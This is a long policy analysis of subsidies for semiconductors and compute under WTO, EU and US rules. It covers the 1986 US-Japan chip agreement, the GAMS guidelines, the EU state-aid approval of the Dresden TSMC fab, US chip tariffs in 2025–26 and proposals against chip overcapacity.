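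The link is weaker still if the government subsidises the data centre and a manufacturer rents computing power from it. The complainant would have to prove that the data centre passed the benefit on. Suppose the subsidy equals 10% of the data centre's revenue, the data centre passes on half in lower prices, and a carmaker spends 1% of its own revenue on computing there. The subsidy is then worth 0.05% of the value of a car. IISD's *An Introduction to Service Subsidies* points out that services are inputs to much of what societies make and export. A subsidy to a service can therefore help thousands of products by amounts too small to challenge. Chip design is probably a better target for a complaint, because it needs far more computing relative to sales than carmaking does.

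### Should subsidy rules cover compute?

The best argument for extending the rules is that governments could otherwise get around them. If governments agreed to limit fab subsidies, one could subsidise its data centres instead and quietly encourage them to buy local chips. A written condition would break the local-content ban, but an informal understanding would be hard to prove.

Poor disclosure is another reason. At least 14 US states don't publish what their data centre exemptions cost, according to Fortune. *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control* (LeRoy and Tarczynska, 2025) identifies at least ten states that each lose $100 million or more a year. LeRoy and Tarczynska work for Good Jobs First, which opposes most such subsidies, but Texas's own figures support their complaint that costs have grown far beyond forecasts.

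New rules could build on *The Future of GATS Article XV* (Cheng, 2011), which proposes a definition of a service subsidy based on the one in the SCM Agreement. The benefit from a subsidy might be easier to measure for rented computing than for a fab, because cloud companies publish hourly prices for AI chips, and a panel could compare those prices with what a subsidised customer paid.

However, subsidies are small compared with what companies spend themselves. The latest yearly costs of the Virginia and Texas exemptions add up to about $2.6 billion, or 0.4% of the $670 billion that Carnegie expected the biggest American technology companies to spend on compute clusters in 2026. Exemptions of that size probably affect which state gets a data centre more than whether a company builds it. Competition between Virginia and Texas costs American taxpayers money but does little harm to a cloud company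 in France, so it isn't really a problem for the WTO. The states may deal with it themselves. According to The Commonwealth Institute, the governor of Texas has proposed ending his state's exemption.

A broad code could also cover free computing for universities, which few governments would want to give up and which does little harm to foreign companies. It would need an exemption for research, but the limits of that exemption would be hard to define because some facilities, such as the EU's AI factories, serve both scientists and start-ups.

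The case for a duty to disclose is stronger than the case for limits. Members must already give each other information on services subsidies under Article XV, and without that information nobody can tell whether limits are worth negotiating. Limits would also need a new remedy, because a country can't put an import duty on computing time. The EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation provides one by letting the Commission stop a company from winning a public contract if foreign subsidies gave it an unfair advantage. Gigafactory bidders must report contributions of €4 million or more from any non-EU country over the previous three years, including tax exemptions. An American bidder that saved enough through Virginia's tax exemption for servers would therefore have to report it, although no WTO rule limits the exemption.

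## What limits on chip subsidies have governments already accepted?

Chip-producing governments have tried four ways of restraining each other. The United States and Japan agreed to manage chip prices in 1986. Six governments adopted guidelines on chip subsidies in 2017, and in 2023 the EU and the United States arranged to tell each other about theirs. EU members also need the European Commission's approval before they subsidize a chipmaker, and only this requirement can stop a subsidy in advance.

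### The 1986 US-Japan agreement

By the mid-1980s Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in memory chips. In 1985 the American industry's trade association complained under Section 301 of US trade law that Japan's market was closed to foreign chips. American chipmakers also filed anti-dumping complaints. The two governments settled the dispute in September 1986 with a five-year agreement that covered prices and market access but set no limits on subsidies.

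The US Commerce Department calculated a minimum price for each Japanese company's main types of memory chip, based on the company's own costs plus a profit margin. If a chip cost one company $2.00 and the margin was 8%, the company couldn't charge less than $2.16 in the United States, while a rival with costs of $1.50 could charge as little as $1.62. Japan's trade ministry also had to monitor the prices of chips exported to other countries. Otherwise, electronics makers in Europe and Asia could have bought Japanese chips for less than their American competitors paid.

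In a side letter, secret at the time, Japan recognised the American industry's expectation that foreign companies would supply slightly more than 20% of the Japanese market within five years, up from less than 10%. The United States treated this as a promise, but Japan did not.

In April 1987 President Reagan decided that Japan was not complying and put 100% duties on about $300 million a year of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. He left chips off the list because American manufacturers needed them. The duties on about $135 million of these goods were a response to low Japanese chip prices in other countries, and he lifted them by November. The duties on the other $165 million were a response to poor access to the Japanese market and stayed in place until 1991.

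The European Community challenged the price monitoring under the GATT because it made chips more expensive for European buyers. Japan replied that its ministry had only given companies advice they were free to ignore. In 1988 a panel ruled against Japan, holding that advice can count as an export restriction under Article XI if companies have strong enough reasons to follow it and the system depends on government action. The ministry collected each company's costs and prices and pressed companies not to export below cost, and some export licences took up to three months. Japan also argued that it was preventing dumping, but the panel answered that the GATT lets importing countries respond to dumping with duties and doesn't authorise exporting countries to restrict their sales. The panel rejected the Community's other claim, that Japan was giving American chips better access than European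 ones, for lack of proof.

Japan then loosened its monitoring of sales to other countries. Memory prices rose steeply in 1988, partly because demand was strong, and the price floors let Japanese producers keep much of the gain. South Korean companies, which were not subject to the floors, expanded. The foreign share of Japan's chip market passed 20% in late 1992, under a second agreement that ran until 1996.

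Article 11 of the WTO's Agreement on Safeguards has since banned arrangements of this kind. It forbids governments from seeking or maintaining export restraints, and a footnote gives export-price monitoring as an example. A new chip agreement that propped up export prices would therefore conflict with both Article 11 and GATT Article XI. A cap on subsidies to domestic fabs would not, because Article XI covers imports and exports, not production.

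### Guidelines that China and Taiwan accepted

When the US-Japan agreement ended, the two countries' chip industries set up what became the World Semiconductor Council. Its members are now the industry associations of China, Taiwan, the EU, Japan, South Korea and the United States. Taiwan joined in 1999 and China in 2006. The six governments meet separately once a year as the Governments/Authorities Meeting on Semiconductors (GAMS). *International Cooperation in the Semiconductor Sector* (Wolff 2022) describes the council's founding talks in Vancouver in August 1996. Wolff, then a lawyer for the American industry, recalls that European officials were so suspicious that they waited in another hotel for news.

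An industry association can join the World Semiconductor Council only if its government has ended tariffs on chips or promised to, according to USTR. The council's charter did not mention subsidies, which Wolff says were not yet a large part of competition. Subsidies were on the governments' agenda by their 2015 meeting, which no Chinese delegation attended, according to the Government/Authorities Meeting on Semiconductors' *Chairman's Summary* (2015). In May 2017 the industry associations proposed guidelines on "regional support", their term for subsidies, in the council's *21st WSC Joint Statement* (2017). The governments endorsed the guidelines that November in Busan, South Korea.

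The guidelines ask that support be transparent, treat foreign companies equally, follow WTO rules and not distort trade or investment. Unlike the SCM Agreement, they also cover services, in this case those of the chip industry. They favour some types of support:

- basic research
- research by groups of companies before they start competing on products
- training
- planning for long-term technical problems
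- measures that increase demand for chips, such as support for AI or self-driving cars, if they don't favour domestic products

Grants for commercial fabs are not on Wolff's list. Beijing's draft subsidy for buyers of Chinese-made graphics processors would fail the condition on demand.

Under the guidelines, a government can ask in writing for details of another's programme. The other government is "expected" to name the recipients, the agencies that pay, and the programme's size and length. If the state bought shares, it should also give the amount and justify the investment. WTO subsidy reports can leave these details out. The guidelines as a whole are not binding, and the only firm duty Wolff finds is that a government "shall consult" if another asks it to. Wolff describes no ceiling on subsidies and no penalty. He recommends that governments start telling each other about subsidies before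 adopting them.

Two clauses appear to go further than WTO rules. One applies to share purchases by any body under a government's "control, direction or substantial influence". This would help cover the state banks and investment funds that, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Semiconductors & the World Trade Organization* (2020), provide much foreign chip support but may not qualify as public bodies under WTO rules. The other says governments should not give subsidies that risk creating capacity that is "not commercially justified". Wolff reads it as a wider definition of harm than the SCM Agreement's.

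China seems to have agreed to less than this. *參加第 18 屆政府間半導體會議（GAMS）出國報告* (2017), a Taiwan Bureau of Foreign Trade report by officials who were in Busan, says China insisted on limiting both clauses to what the SCM Agreement already covers. The passage on capacity that Wolff quotes refers to the SCM Agreement, so China can reasonably argue that it accepted nothing new. The limit on the share-buying clause probably mattered more to China than to anyone else, because so much of its support comes from its national chip fund.

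### Testing the guidelines

The governments agreed in Busan that each would answer questions about up to five programmes. Two years later, in Honolulu, they presented their assessments. According to *參加第 20 屆政府間半導體會議（GAMS）出國報告* (2019), an unusually frank report by Taiwan's Bureau of Foreign Trade, the EU, Japan, South Korea and the United States each said that all five of their own programmes met the guidelines. Taiwan explained how its five applied the guidelines, and the EU's delegates said that these programmes complied too. Because each government assessed its own programmes, these results are weak evidence that anyone was following the guidelines.

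China didn't assess its five programmes, which included Made in China 2025 and regional funds in Shanghai and Hubei. A vice-president of the national chip fund explained how it worked but didn't say whether it met the guidelines. The Taiwanese officials counted this fund as a sixth programme, although China's list already included it under its usual nickname, the "Big Fund". When other delegations asked about Made in China 2025, the vice-president said he didn't know the plan, and a Chinese official said it was not mainly about chips. The official added that the guidelines were voluntary and that the governments were neglecting a 10% fall in the industry's worldwide revenue.

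At the governments' own meeting two days later, China opposed a proposal for each member to submit two more programmes. It said members should first agree on the purpose of the exchange and should spend their time on current conditions in the industry. It also refused to keep sharing information and suggested meeting only every two or three years. The American chair had put all the conclusions into a single text, so the dispute also blocked a passage on giving chipmakers time to replace a restricted chemical. After several hours the meeting closed without an agreed statement. People who had attended told the Taiwanese delegation that this had never happened before.

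The exchange did resume. The World Semiconductor Council (2026) counts 42 programmes reviewed in two phases. That total would match five programmes from each of the six members, then two more from each, so China seems to have accepted the extra reviews it had opposed. Governments discussed another 12 in Berlin in 2024 and in Busan in 2025. The council says the exchanges have filled some gaps in WTO reporting.

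By June 2026 the process was faltering again. The governments had not committed to a workshop on subsidies at that October's meeting in Sapporo, and nine years after the guidelines they still disagreed about what counts as support. The council asked whether they would finish reviewing the last 12 programmes, start on new ones or move to informal exchanges.

Neither Wolff nor the Taiwanese officials mention any government that changed or withdrew a subsidy because of the guidelines. The industry also has a conflict of interest in monitoring subsidies, since its members receive them. Bosch's representative chaired the council's 2026 meeting and TSMC's led the Taiwanese delegation, and both companies own part of a Dresden fab that is getting €5 billion from Germany.

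The same governments have had more success limiting tariffs. In 2006 they agreed to abolish duties on packages that contain several chips. In 2017, under American and European pressure, China promised to provide, that same day, the spreadsheet behind a disputed tariff increase. Tariffs are easier for outsiders to check because the rates are published and importers can verify them at the border, while checking a subsidy may require the terms of a share purchase that only the fund and the company know.

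### What the EU and the United States tell each other

The EU and the United States agreed in 2023 to share information about their chip subsidies. They did so through the Trade and Technology Council, a forum they had created in 2021. CSIS says the aim was to avoid a subsidy "race to the bottom", and that the two sides also set up a system to warn each other of chip shortages.

Such an exchange could save both sides money. Suppose a company tells Germany that the United States has offered it $8 billion, when the real offer is $5 billion. If German officials can ask their American counterparts, they don't have to bid against the false figure. But the arrangement doesn't cap subsidies, and a government that learns of a high offer can still beat it. Tréhu (2024), in *Transatlantic Cooperation on Semiconductors*, found both the measures of success and the plans for carrying out such cooperation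 vague.

The exchange did little to restrain at least one government. Germany had offered Intel €6.8 billion for a fab in Magdeburg, and in June 2023, with the arrangement in place, it raised the offer to €9.9 billion. Construction and energy had become more expensive and Intel planned a more advanced plant, so the increase may not have been a response to American subsidies. Intel cancelled the project in 2025.

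At the forum's last ministerial meeting before Donald Trump returned to office, in April 2024, the two sides said they intended to extend the arrangement for three years, into 2027. It may still formally exist, but there is little public sign that either government uses it.

### Approval before payment in the EU

A German grant to a fab is legal under EU law only if the Commission approves it, and Germany may not pay before then. If it pays anyway, the Commission can order it to recover the money with interest, as it did with Greece over Hellenic Shipyards. (Arms production can escape this control under Article 346.)

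The European Chips Act requires most fab projects to be the first of their kind in the EU. The plant must offer something that no existing or committed plant in the EU offers, such as a smaller node, a new wafer material or lower energy use, but the technology can already be in use elsewhere in the world. The requirement is meant to stop member states from paying companies to move existing production from one country to another.

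The Commission also asks for proof of a funding gap, which is roughly the amount by which the project falls short of being worthwhile for the company. Take an invented fab that costs €10 billion and would earn €800 million a year for ten years, for investors who require a 10% return:

- value today of ten years' earnings: €4.9 billion
- cost of the fab: €10 billion
- funding gap: €5.1 billion

In 2022 the Commission said that governments might cover the whole gap if the plant would otherwise not exist in Europe.

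The company largely supplies the forecasts used to calculate the gap, and it has a reason to make them pessimistic if it wants a larger grant. The Commission therefore asks companies to share unexpected profits. If our fab earned €1.2 billion a year instead of €800 million, the true gap would have been only €2.6 billion, and about €2.5 billion of the grant would have been unnecessary. A government entitled to half the excess would recover about €1.2 billion in today's money. The American CHIPS Act has a similar rule for companies that receive $150 million or more.

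The gap also depends on what other governments offer. If the company could make €1 billion in profit by building in Asia instead, Europe would have to pay €6.1 billion to attract the fab. If an Asian government then added a €2 billion grant, the figure would rise to €8.1 billion. The test limits aid to what the company needs, but that amount rises with every foreign subsidy.

### The Dresden decision

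On 20 August 2024 the Commission approved a €5 billion German grant to European Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, a joint venture in which TSMC holds 70% and Bosch, Infineon and NXP hold 10% each. The fab will cost more than €10 billion, so Germany is paying for up to half of it. The company plans to reach full production of 480,000 wafers a year in 2029, mostly for cars and industrial equipment. Over ten years at that rate, the grant comes to about €1,040 a wafer.

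The Commission found that the joint venture would not have built in Europe without the grant and that the amount was no more than its proven funding gap. The figures behind that gap are confidential, so an outsider can't repeat the calculation. In return for the money, the joint venture made several promises:

- to share profits above current expectations with Germany
- to take orders from any customer, not just its owners
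- to help small companies and universities use its technology
- to give priority to European orders in a supply crisis

The plant passed the first-of-a-kind test although its technology is not new. It will make chips at 28/22 and 16/12 nanometres, and TSMC had been producing both generations in Taiwan for about a decade or more. But Europe had no plant open to outside customers that offered this range, including the transistor design used for the 16/12-nanometre chips. GlobalFoundries, which already made 28- and 22-nanometre chips in Dresden, objected publicly that the grant would distort competition.

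The Commission judged that the TSMC grant would have only a limited effect on competition within the EU. But in December 2025 it approved €495 million of German aid for the Dresden plant of GlobalFoundries, a nearby competitor that had complained about the TSMC grant. The first-of-a-kind test did not prevent this second subsidy.

Even with the Commission's approval, another member could still challenge the grant at the WTO by proving harm. Germany might use the funding-gap calculation in its defence, as evidence that the grant covers only the extra cost of building in Dresden.

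### Priority orders in a crisis

The Chips Act also lets the EU claim some supply from the plants it helps. Officials monitor the market for shortages, and if the Council, which represents member governments, declares a crisis, the Commission can order certain plants to make scarce chips for critical sectors, such as health care or defence, before they serve other customers. The plants must charge a fair price, and the Commission can penalise a company that refuses an order.

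A priority order would give governments some of the protection against shortages that they pay for, but only for chips the plant can make. The Dresden fab could help carmakers or hospitals, but not a developer short of advanced AI processors.

Foreign customers might wait longer as a result, and their governments could call the order a hidden export restriction. The 1988 panel's reasoning would help them, because the panel judged a measure by its effect rather than its legal form. The EU would have a better defence than Japan had, because Article XI permits temporary export restrictions to relieve critical shortages of essential products.

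The Act aims to raise the EU's share of the world chip market to 20% by 2030, but the EU's Court of Auditors reported in April 2025 that the Commission's forecast was 11.7%. In September 2025 all 27 members called for a revised Act, and the Commission held a consultation that autumn, aiming to propose one in 2026. Until a revision becomes law, the 2023 tests apply.

### Who can say no?

| Arrangement | What governments disclose | Limit | Penalty |
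|---|---|---|---|
| US-Japan agreement, 1986–96 | Companies' costs and prices | Minimum prices and a market share target, no limit on subsidies | American duties on other Japanese goods |
| GAMS guidelines, since 2017 | Details of selected programmes | WTO standards, not binding | None |
| EU-US exchange, since 2023 | Chip subsidies, in confidence | None | None |
| EU state aid control | The full plan, before payment | Funding gap, usually a first-of-a-kind plant | Repayment with interest |

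EU control works because member states have given the Commission the power to veto subsidies, which no government has given the WTO or GAMS. They accepted this as part of a common market with its own courts, and the United States and China are unlikely to accept anything similar for chips alone. The funding-gap test would be easier to adopt. Governments could publish the calculation behind each large grant without giving anyone else a veto, although companies would resist revealing their forecasts.

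The Commission can veto chip subsidies, but it has not been strict about them. Its published decisions on first-of-a-kind fabs up to the end of 2025 were approvals, though it may have persuaded governments to reduce some plans before they formally applied. It also has a conflict of interest, because it wrote the Chips Act and wants the EU's share of chip production to grow. An authority that judged American, Chinese and European grants alike would have less reason to favour any of them. GAMS is the only one of these arrangements that includes both China and Taiwan, but it has not settled what it should count as a subsidy.

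## What joint rules are now proposed against subsidised chip overcapacity?

Joint rules against subsidised chip overcapacity exist only as proposals and statements of intent. The GAMS governments still disagree about what counts as chip support, while the United States has acted alone, mostly through tariffs. In October 2026 the United States and 14 other signatories promised to work together against overcapacity in five industries, including foundational chips. Seven weeks later the US government accused several of the other signatories of having excess capacity and proposed tariffs on their goods.

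### The tariff on Chinese chips due in June 2027

In December 2025 the US Trade Representative (USTR) finished a year-long Section 301 investigation of China's chip policies. Its *Notice of Action* (2025) counts more than 100 Chinese national and local plans for the industry over 25 years, with over 170 numerical targets. China's last published market share targets were 56% of international chip sales and 80% of domestic sales. USTR concluded that Chinese companies can meet such targets only by displacing foreign ones. The Chinese Embassy in Washington opposed any tariffs, according to Zawya's *US delays announcement of China chip tariffs until 2027*.

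The new tariff is 0% until 23 June 2027. USTR must announce the higher rate at least 30 days before then, and will add it to the 50% tariff the United States already charges on Chinese chips over a technology transfer dispute. Although the investigation was about older chips, the 18 tariff lines include all processors and memory, as well as raw silicon and transistors.

Even a high tariff rate might have little effect, because the United States imports few chips directly from China. Most Chinese chips arrive inside other goods or after packaging in a third country, according to *Public Comments Submitted in Response to USTR Initiation of Section 301 Investigations* by Kilcrease and Gertz (2026) of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The existing 50% tariff has the same problem.

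The tariff also has a weak legal basis at the WTO. In 2020 a panel found that earlier Section 301 tariffs on Chinese goods broke the GATT's rules on equal treatment and on agreed tariff ceilings. The United States appealed, so that ruling has no force, but the same reasoning would probably apply to the chip tariff. A countervailing duty would be lawful only after an investigation of subsidy and injury.

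### The January 2026 tariff on AI chips

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the US president restrict imports that threaten national security. Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) contains President Trump's order of 14 January 2026 under this law. The Commerce Secretary had found that the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs, but the order put a 25% tariff on only a narrow group of AI chips and products containing them.

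Mondaq (2026) gives two performance bands that define which chips the tariff covers. Officials score a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores roughly 15,800. That score is within the lower band of 14,000 to 17,500, and the chip's memory speed fits the band too. Supply Chain Dive names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as the main chips affected. Nvidia's newer B200 is too powerful for either band, so the tariff does not cover it.

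The order exempts chips for American data centres, repairs, research, start-ups, consumer products, civil industry and the public sector, which leaves few American uses to tax. The tariff mainly affects chips that pass through the United States to other countries, because the government doesn't refund it when the importer re-exports them. In December 2025 Trump had agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to China in return for 25% of the proceeds, and the tariff looks like a way to collect that share. The tariff gives companies little reason to build a fab in the United States.

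The data centre exemption applies to sites that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, and it may not last. The Commerce Secretary was due to update Trump on data centre chips by 1 July 2026, but the department had not published an update by late August, according to Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*. Stan cites a Computer and Communications Industry Association estimate that ending the exemption would cost the American economy $90 billion a year. The association's members include some of the largest data centre owners, so they have an interest in a high figure.

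The January order also describes a second phase, with "significant" tariffs on a broad range of chips and relief for companies that invest in American chip production. As of early December 2026, the US government had not announced this phase. Taiwan's cabinet said in late November that it was still waiting for the broader rates, according to UDN's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the principle in September as "if you build here, you don't pay". The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026) reports that officials were also considering tariffs on laptops, game consoles and servers, and separate quotas for each country. Trump has since warned that companies without American plants could face duties of up to 300%, depending on the industry (Báo Mới's *Samsung và SK hynix đối mặt sức ép thuế quan bán dẫn* (2026)).

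### Fabs in exchange for duty-free imports

Under terms Taiwan has already negotiated, a Taiwanese company building an American fab can import chips duty-free up to 2.5 times the new plant's capacity, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Planned U.S. chip tariffs to tie exemptions to local production*. The limit falls to 1.5 times once the plant is finished. Taiwan expects a tariff of no more than 15% on chips above the quota.

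For a fab that can make 20,000 wafers a month, the quota would be 50,000 wafers a month during construction and 30,000 afterwards. At $20,000 a wafer, 30,000 wafers are worth $600 million, so a 15% tariff on them would cost $90 million a month, or about $1.1 billion a year. Over three years, the exemption could be worth more than a $3 billion grant, without appearing in any budget. It would be worth much less if most of the chips entered the country inside phones and computers that the tariff didn't cover.

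The exemption looks like a subsidy under the SCM Agreement because the government gives up revenue it would otherwise collect. By the reasoning of the Boeing 777X ruling, requiring a company to produce in the United States does not make the exemption a prohibited subsidy. The quotas are harder to defend under the GATT because they give Taiwanese chips better terms than chips from countries without a deal.

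The same fab can also get financing from Taiwan's government, which has made a first $800 million available to companies that invest in the United States, according to UDN's *半導體赴美投資享2.5倍豁免 經部力爭晶片鏈豁免美關稅*. On 4 December, Taiwan's economy minister said talks were continuing on which suppliers of tools and materials would also be exempt from US tariffs.

Korean officials expect Washington to demand a similar deal from them. Samsung and SK Hynix are already building in Texas and Indiana, but memory makers keep their costs down by concentrating production in very large clusters, most of which are in South Korea. American export controls are another obstacle. Báo Mới reports that SK Hynix's subsidiary Solidigm cancelled two memory plants in New York, worth about $45 billion, because Washington had not licensed American equipment for a plant in Dalian, China, that was supposed to help pay for them.

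### What fifteen signatories promised

The United States chaired the G20, a group of large economies, in 2026 and made excess capacity a priority. When G20 trade ministers met in Milwaukee on 30 September and 1 October, "a handful of members" rejected joint action, according to the American chair's statement quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea joins 14 economies in pact against industrial overcapacity*. On 7 October the United States issued a statement with the economies that agreed.

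The signatories were Argentina, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Mexico, Poland, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU sets tariffs for its members, so the 15 signatories have only 11 separate trade policies. The signatures of Germany, France, Italy and Poland still matter because national governments pay for most European chip subsidies.

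China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the African Union did not sign the statement, according to Freedom Bunker's *15 Economies Sign US-Led Statement Against Industrial Overcapacity* (2026). Taiwan, which is not in the G20, did not sign either. Of the five economies with the most fab capacity, therefore, only Japan, South Korea and the United States signed.

USTR's *Joint Ministerial Statement on Addressing Structural Excess Capacity and Production* (2026) describes structural excess capacity as capacity and production that:

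- persistently exceed global demand
- would not exist under market conditions
- result at least partly from government policies

The signatories agreed to set up a "platform", or working group, for each of five sectors: foundational chips, cars, batteries, chemicals and solar panels. They promised to share non-confidential data and to explore "complementary actions" to defend their economies. They did not promise to limit their own subsidies, and the statement has no penalties. Other countries may join.

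Senior officials first met on the day of the statement, alongside an OECD trade committee. They had promised technical meetings before December to write the platforms' terms of reference. As of early December, no government seems to have said publicly whether these meetings took place.

The statement names the Global Forum on Steel Excess Capacity, which grew out of G20 talks in 2016, as a precedent. That precedent is not encouraging, because China left the forum after 2019 and the October signatories themselves say that excess capacity has worsened since 2016.

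### Are there too many foundational chips?

The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* responded the next day with *'Overcapacity' Must Not Become a New Pretext for Trade Protectionism* (2026), which argued that demand for the listed products is growing quickly, that some parts of the chip industry still face shortages, and that production naturally concentrates where it is cheapest. China's Commerce Ministry had already said that most G20 members held divergent positions, Freedom Bunker reports.

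The newspaper is partly right about chips. Kilcrease and Gertz, who want strong action against China, accept that its main chipmakers use about the normal share of their capacity for the industry. However, China has roughly doubled its capacity for mature chips since 2015, and it accounts for over half of the world's planned expansion. The October statement covers this by including excess capacity that governments expect.

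A glut can develop even while demand grows. If demand grows by 5% a year and capacity by 10%, an industry that starts in balance has 26% more capacity than it needs after five years. But a forecast of overcapacity could easily be wrong, and a government that acts on it would be restricting plants before they had caused any harm. Much of China's new production may be for its own market, where many of the world's chips go. The foundational chip platform most needs to establish whether the plants will later depend on exports, and it will have to do so without China's data.

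Signing is also risky for a government that subsidises its own factories. India pays production-linked incentives, which rise with a company's output, in sectors including chips, solar panels and batteries. The Global Trade Research Initiative, a New Delhi think tank, warned that the platforms could give Washington more legitimacy to challenge India's industrial expansion (The New Indian Express, 2026). Its founder, Ajay Srivastava, said India's signature did not mean it accepted the American view of Indian manufacturing.

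### Tariffs on the other signatories

The EU, India, Japan, South Korea and Mexico were all under American investigation for excess capacity when they signed, as Okun noted in *Trump needs partners when it comes to China's overcapacity*. On 25 November 2026, USTR ruled against 14 economies, including all of these except Mexico, whose case it has not yet decided (USTR 2026).

National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) reports that chips were among the reasons for the findings against five economies. Crowell & Moring's *USTR Proposes New Section 301 Tariffs On 14 Economies* (2026) gives the proposed tariff rates.

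| Economy | Signed in October? | Proposed tariff | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | No | Up to 20% | Up to 40% if commitments are unsatisfactory |
| Japan | Yes | Up to 15% | Up to 20% if commitments are unsatisfactory |
| South Korea | Yes | Up to 15% | Up to 25% if commitments are unsatisfactory |
| Taiwan | No | Up to 15% | Up to 25% if commitments are unsatisfactory |
| Singapore | No | Up to 20% | 10% with a trade agreement |

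The proposed tariffs cover nearly all goods from each economy. Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't* reports that chips, servers and most chipmaking equipment are exempt unless they come from China, in which case they would face tariffs of up to 10%. The United States would therefore respond to South Korea's chip subsidies partly with tariffs on South Korean televisions and printers. Companies can comment until 5 January 2027, and USTR must announce its final action by 11 March.

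USTR also changed its definition of excess capacity. When it opened the investigations in March, it was looking for factory capacity left unused because of government support. By November, capacity only had to be persistently above what market conditions would produce. The November definition does not include the October statement's requirement that capacity exceed global demand.

The new definition made it much easier to find against South Korea. Memory chips are scarce, so a test based on world demand would probably have cleared South Korean memory plants. USTR instead objected to the tax breaks, infrastructure and other support behind the country's expansion. It warned that the new plants could create an oversupply as soon as they opened, even if demand stayed high (Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. takes aim at Korea's chip expansion*).

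American fabs could also fail the November test. If Lee is right that Samsung and TSMC built in the United States because of subsidies, the market would not have produced that capacity. Any signatory could say so in the platform on foundational chips if the plants made such chips.

USTR also worries that so much of the world's memory comes from South Korea. This is a reasonable concern because a natural disaster or war could disrupt supply, but it justifies building more plants elsewhere and doesn't show that South Korea has too many.

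Excess capacity probably did not determine the tariff rates. The proposals largely replace tariffs that the US Supreme Court struck down in February 2026. The 15% rate for Japan, South Korea and the EU matches ceilings in their earlier trade deals. The Korea Times' *Gov't, industry to discuss US tariffs targeting excess capacity* (2026) reports that South Korea won its ceiling by promising to invest $350 billion in the United States.

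In *USTR's Overcapacity Findings*, an analysis for CSIS, Gundermann (2026) argues that the tariffs will hurt American efforts to solve global overcapacity. A government whose chip programme USTR has just called "unreasonable" has less reason to share data about it. However, USTR is also asking for comments on whether to negotiate a plurilateral agreement on excess capacity and what it should contain (Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *U.S. Trade Representative Issues Determination In Structural Excess Capacity Investigations* (2026)).

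### The 2020 plan to rewrite the subsidy rules

The most detailed answer from governments is older. In January 2020 the trade ministers of the United States, the EU and Japan published a joint statement on how they would strengthen the SCM Agreement. They wanted to add four kinds of subsidy to the two it already prohibits:

- unlimited guarantees
- aid to a failing company without a credible restructuring plan
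- aid to a company that cannot get long-term private finance, in an industry with overcapacity
- certain direct cancellations of debt

For other subsidies, the ministers proposed to make the subsidising government prove that the subsidy did no serious harm to trade or capacity. This would apply to excessively large subsidies, those that keep uncompetitive companies in business, those that create massive manufacturing capacity without private investors, and those that make an input cheaper at home than for export. A government that could not prove its case would have to withdraw the subsidy at once. The proposal resembles the 5% presumption that lapsed at the end of 1999, but the ministers gave no figure for "excessively large".

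Under the change, if our $3 billion fab grant counted as excessively large, the government that paid it would have to show that nobody had suffered serious harm. Japan might have found this requirement uncomfortable, because it has since financed the chipmaker Rapidus mostly with public money.

The ministers also wanted to penalise undisclosed subsidies. If one member reported another's, the subsidy would become prohibited unless the government that paid it supplied the missing information in time. They argued for a broader definition of "public body" so that the rules would cover more of the state banks and funds that invest in Chinese chipmakers.

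Because the plan would amend a WTO agreement, it would ideally bind every member, so no chip producer could gain by staying outside. That would require China to agree to rules written largely with it in mind. Enforcement would also depend on WTO rulings, which the losing party can still block. The three governments have not turned the plan into WTO rules.

### A club for mature chips

Kilcrease and Gertz propose a binding agreement that doesn't need China's consent. The United States, the EU and Japan would form the core of a "chips club" for mature chips, and other partners could join. The United States accounts for about 25% of the world's final chip consumption and the EU for about 20%, so the club's power would come mainly from its members' demand for chips.

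Each member would exclude Chinese mature chips from government purchases and let suppliers from other members compete for those contracts. Defence ministries would buy only from members' suppliers unless none were suitable. Members would also need legal powers to block Chinese chips from sensitive uses such as power grids. But direct government purchases make up only about 1% of the chip market, so these rules would not keep many fabs open.

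More importantly, members would impose a common tariff on Chinese chips, including those inside other products. They would trade chips with each other duty-free. At 50%, customs would collect $15 on a $30 Chinese chip in a $600 phone, wherever the phone was assembled. Officials could instead charge a fixed amount per chip. Either way, they would need to know who made each chip, and a car can contain more than a thousand. Kilcrease and Gertz hope that an American procurement ban on certain Chinese chips, which takes effect in December 2027, will lead companies to learn to trace chips.

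The club would be much more lenient on subsidies. Members would report their incentive programmes, shares in chipmakers and other non-commercial help to each other. If a member failed to report a programme, the others could put countervailing duties on chips from the subsidised fabs. The club would not cap subsidies, so a member that reported a $10 billion grant would have met its obligation. Like the EU-US exchange, the club would leave members free to outbid each other. The duties would also miss most members' chips if they applied only to chips imported on their own rather than inside other products.

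The common tariff deals with one kind of free rider. Suppose the United States taxed Chinese chips and Germany did not. German carmakers would have cheaper parts than their American competitors, and Chinese chipmakers would redirect their sales to Germany. Kilcrease and Gertz point to a similar pattern in 2025, when the US trade deficit with China fell to its lowest since 2001 while China's worldwide surplus reached a record $1.2 trillion. With a common tariff, a manufacturer outside the club could still buy cheap Chinese chips, but it would pay the duty on any product it sold to a member.

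A limit on members' own subsidies would create a different free-rider problem. If members make 60% of some type of chip and cut their output by 10%, world supply falls by 6%. If the price also rises by 6%, an outsider selling $10 billion of the chips earns an extra $600 million without giving up any subsidies, and has a reason to expand. The club avoids this problem by leaving its members' subsidies alone, but it therefore does little about their share of any overcapacity.

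Kilcrease and Gertz also want members to restrict investment in Chinese mature-chip fabs. Even the United States does not yet do this, because its controls on investment in China cover only advanced chips. Europe may be the hardest partner to persuade, because it is developing a preference for European suppliers and would have to extend it to American companies.

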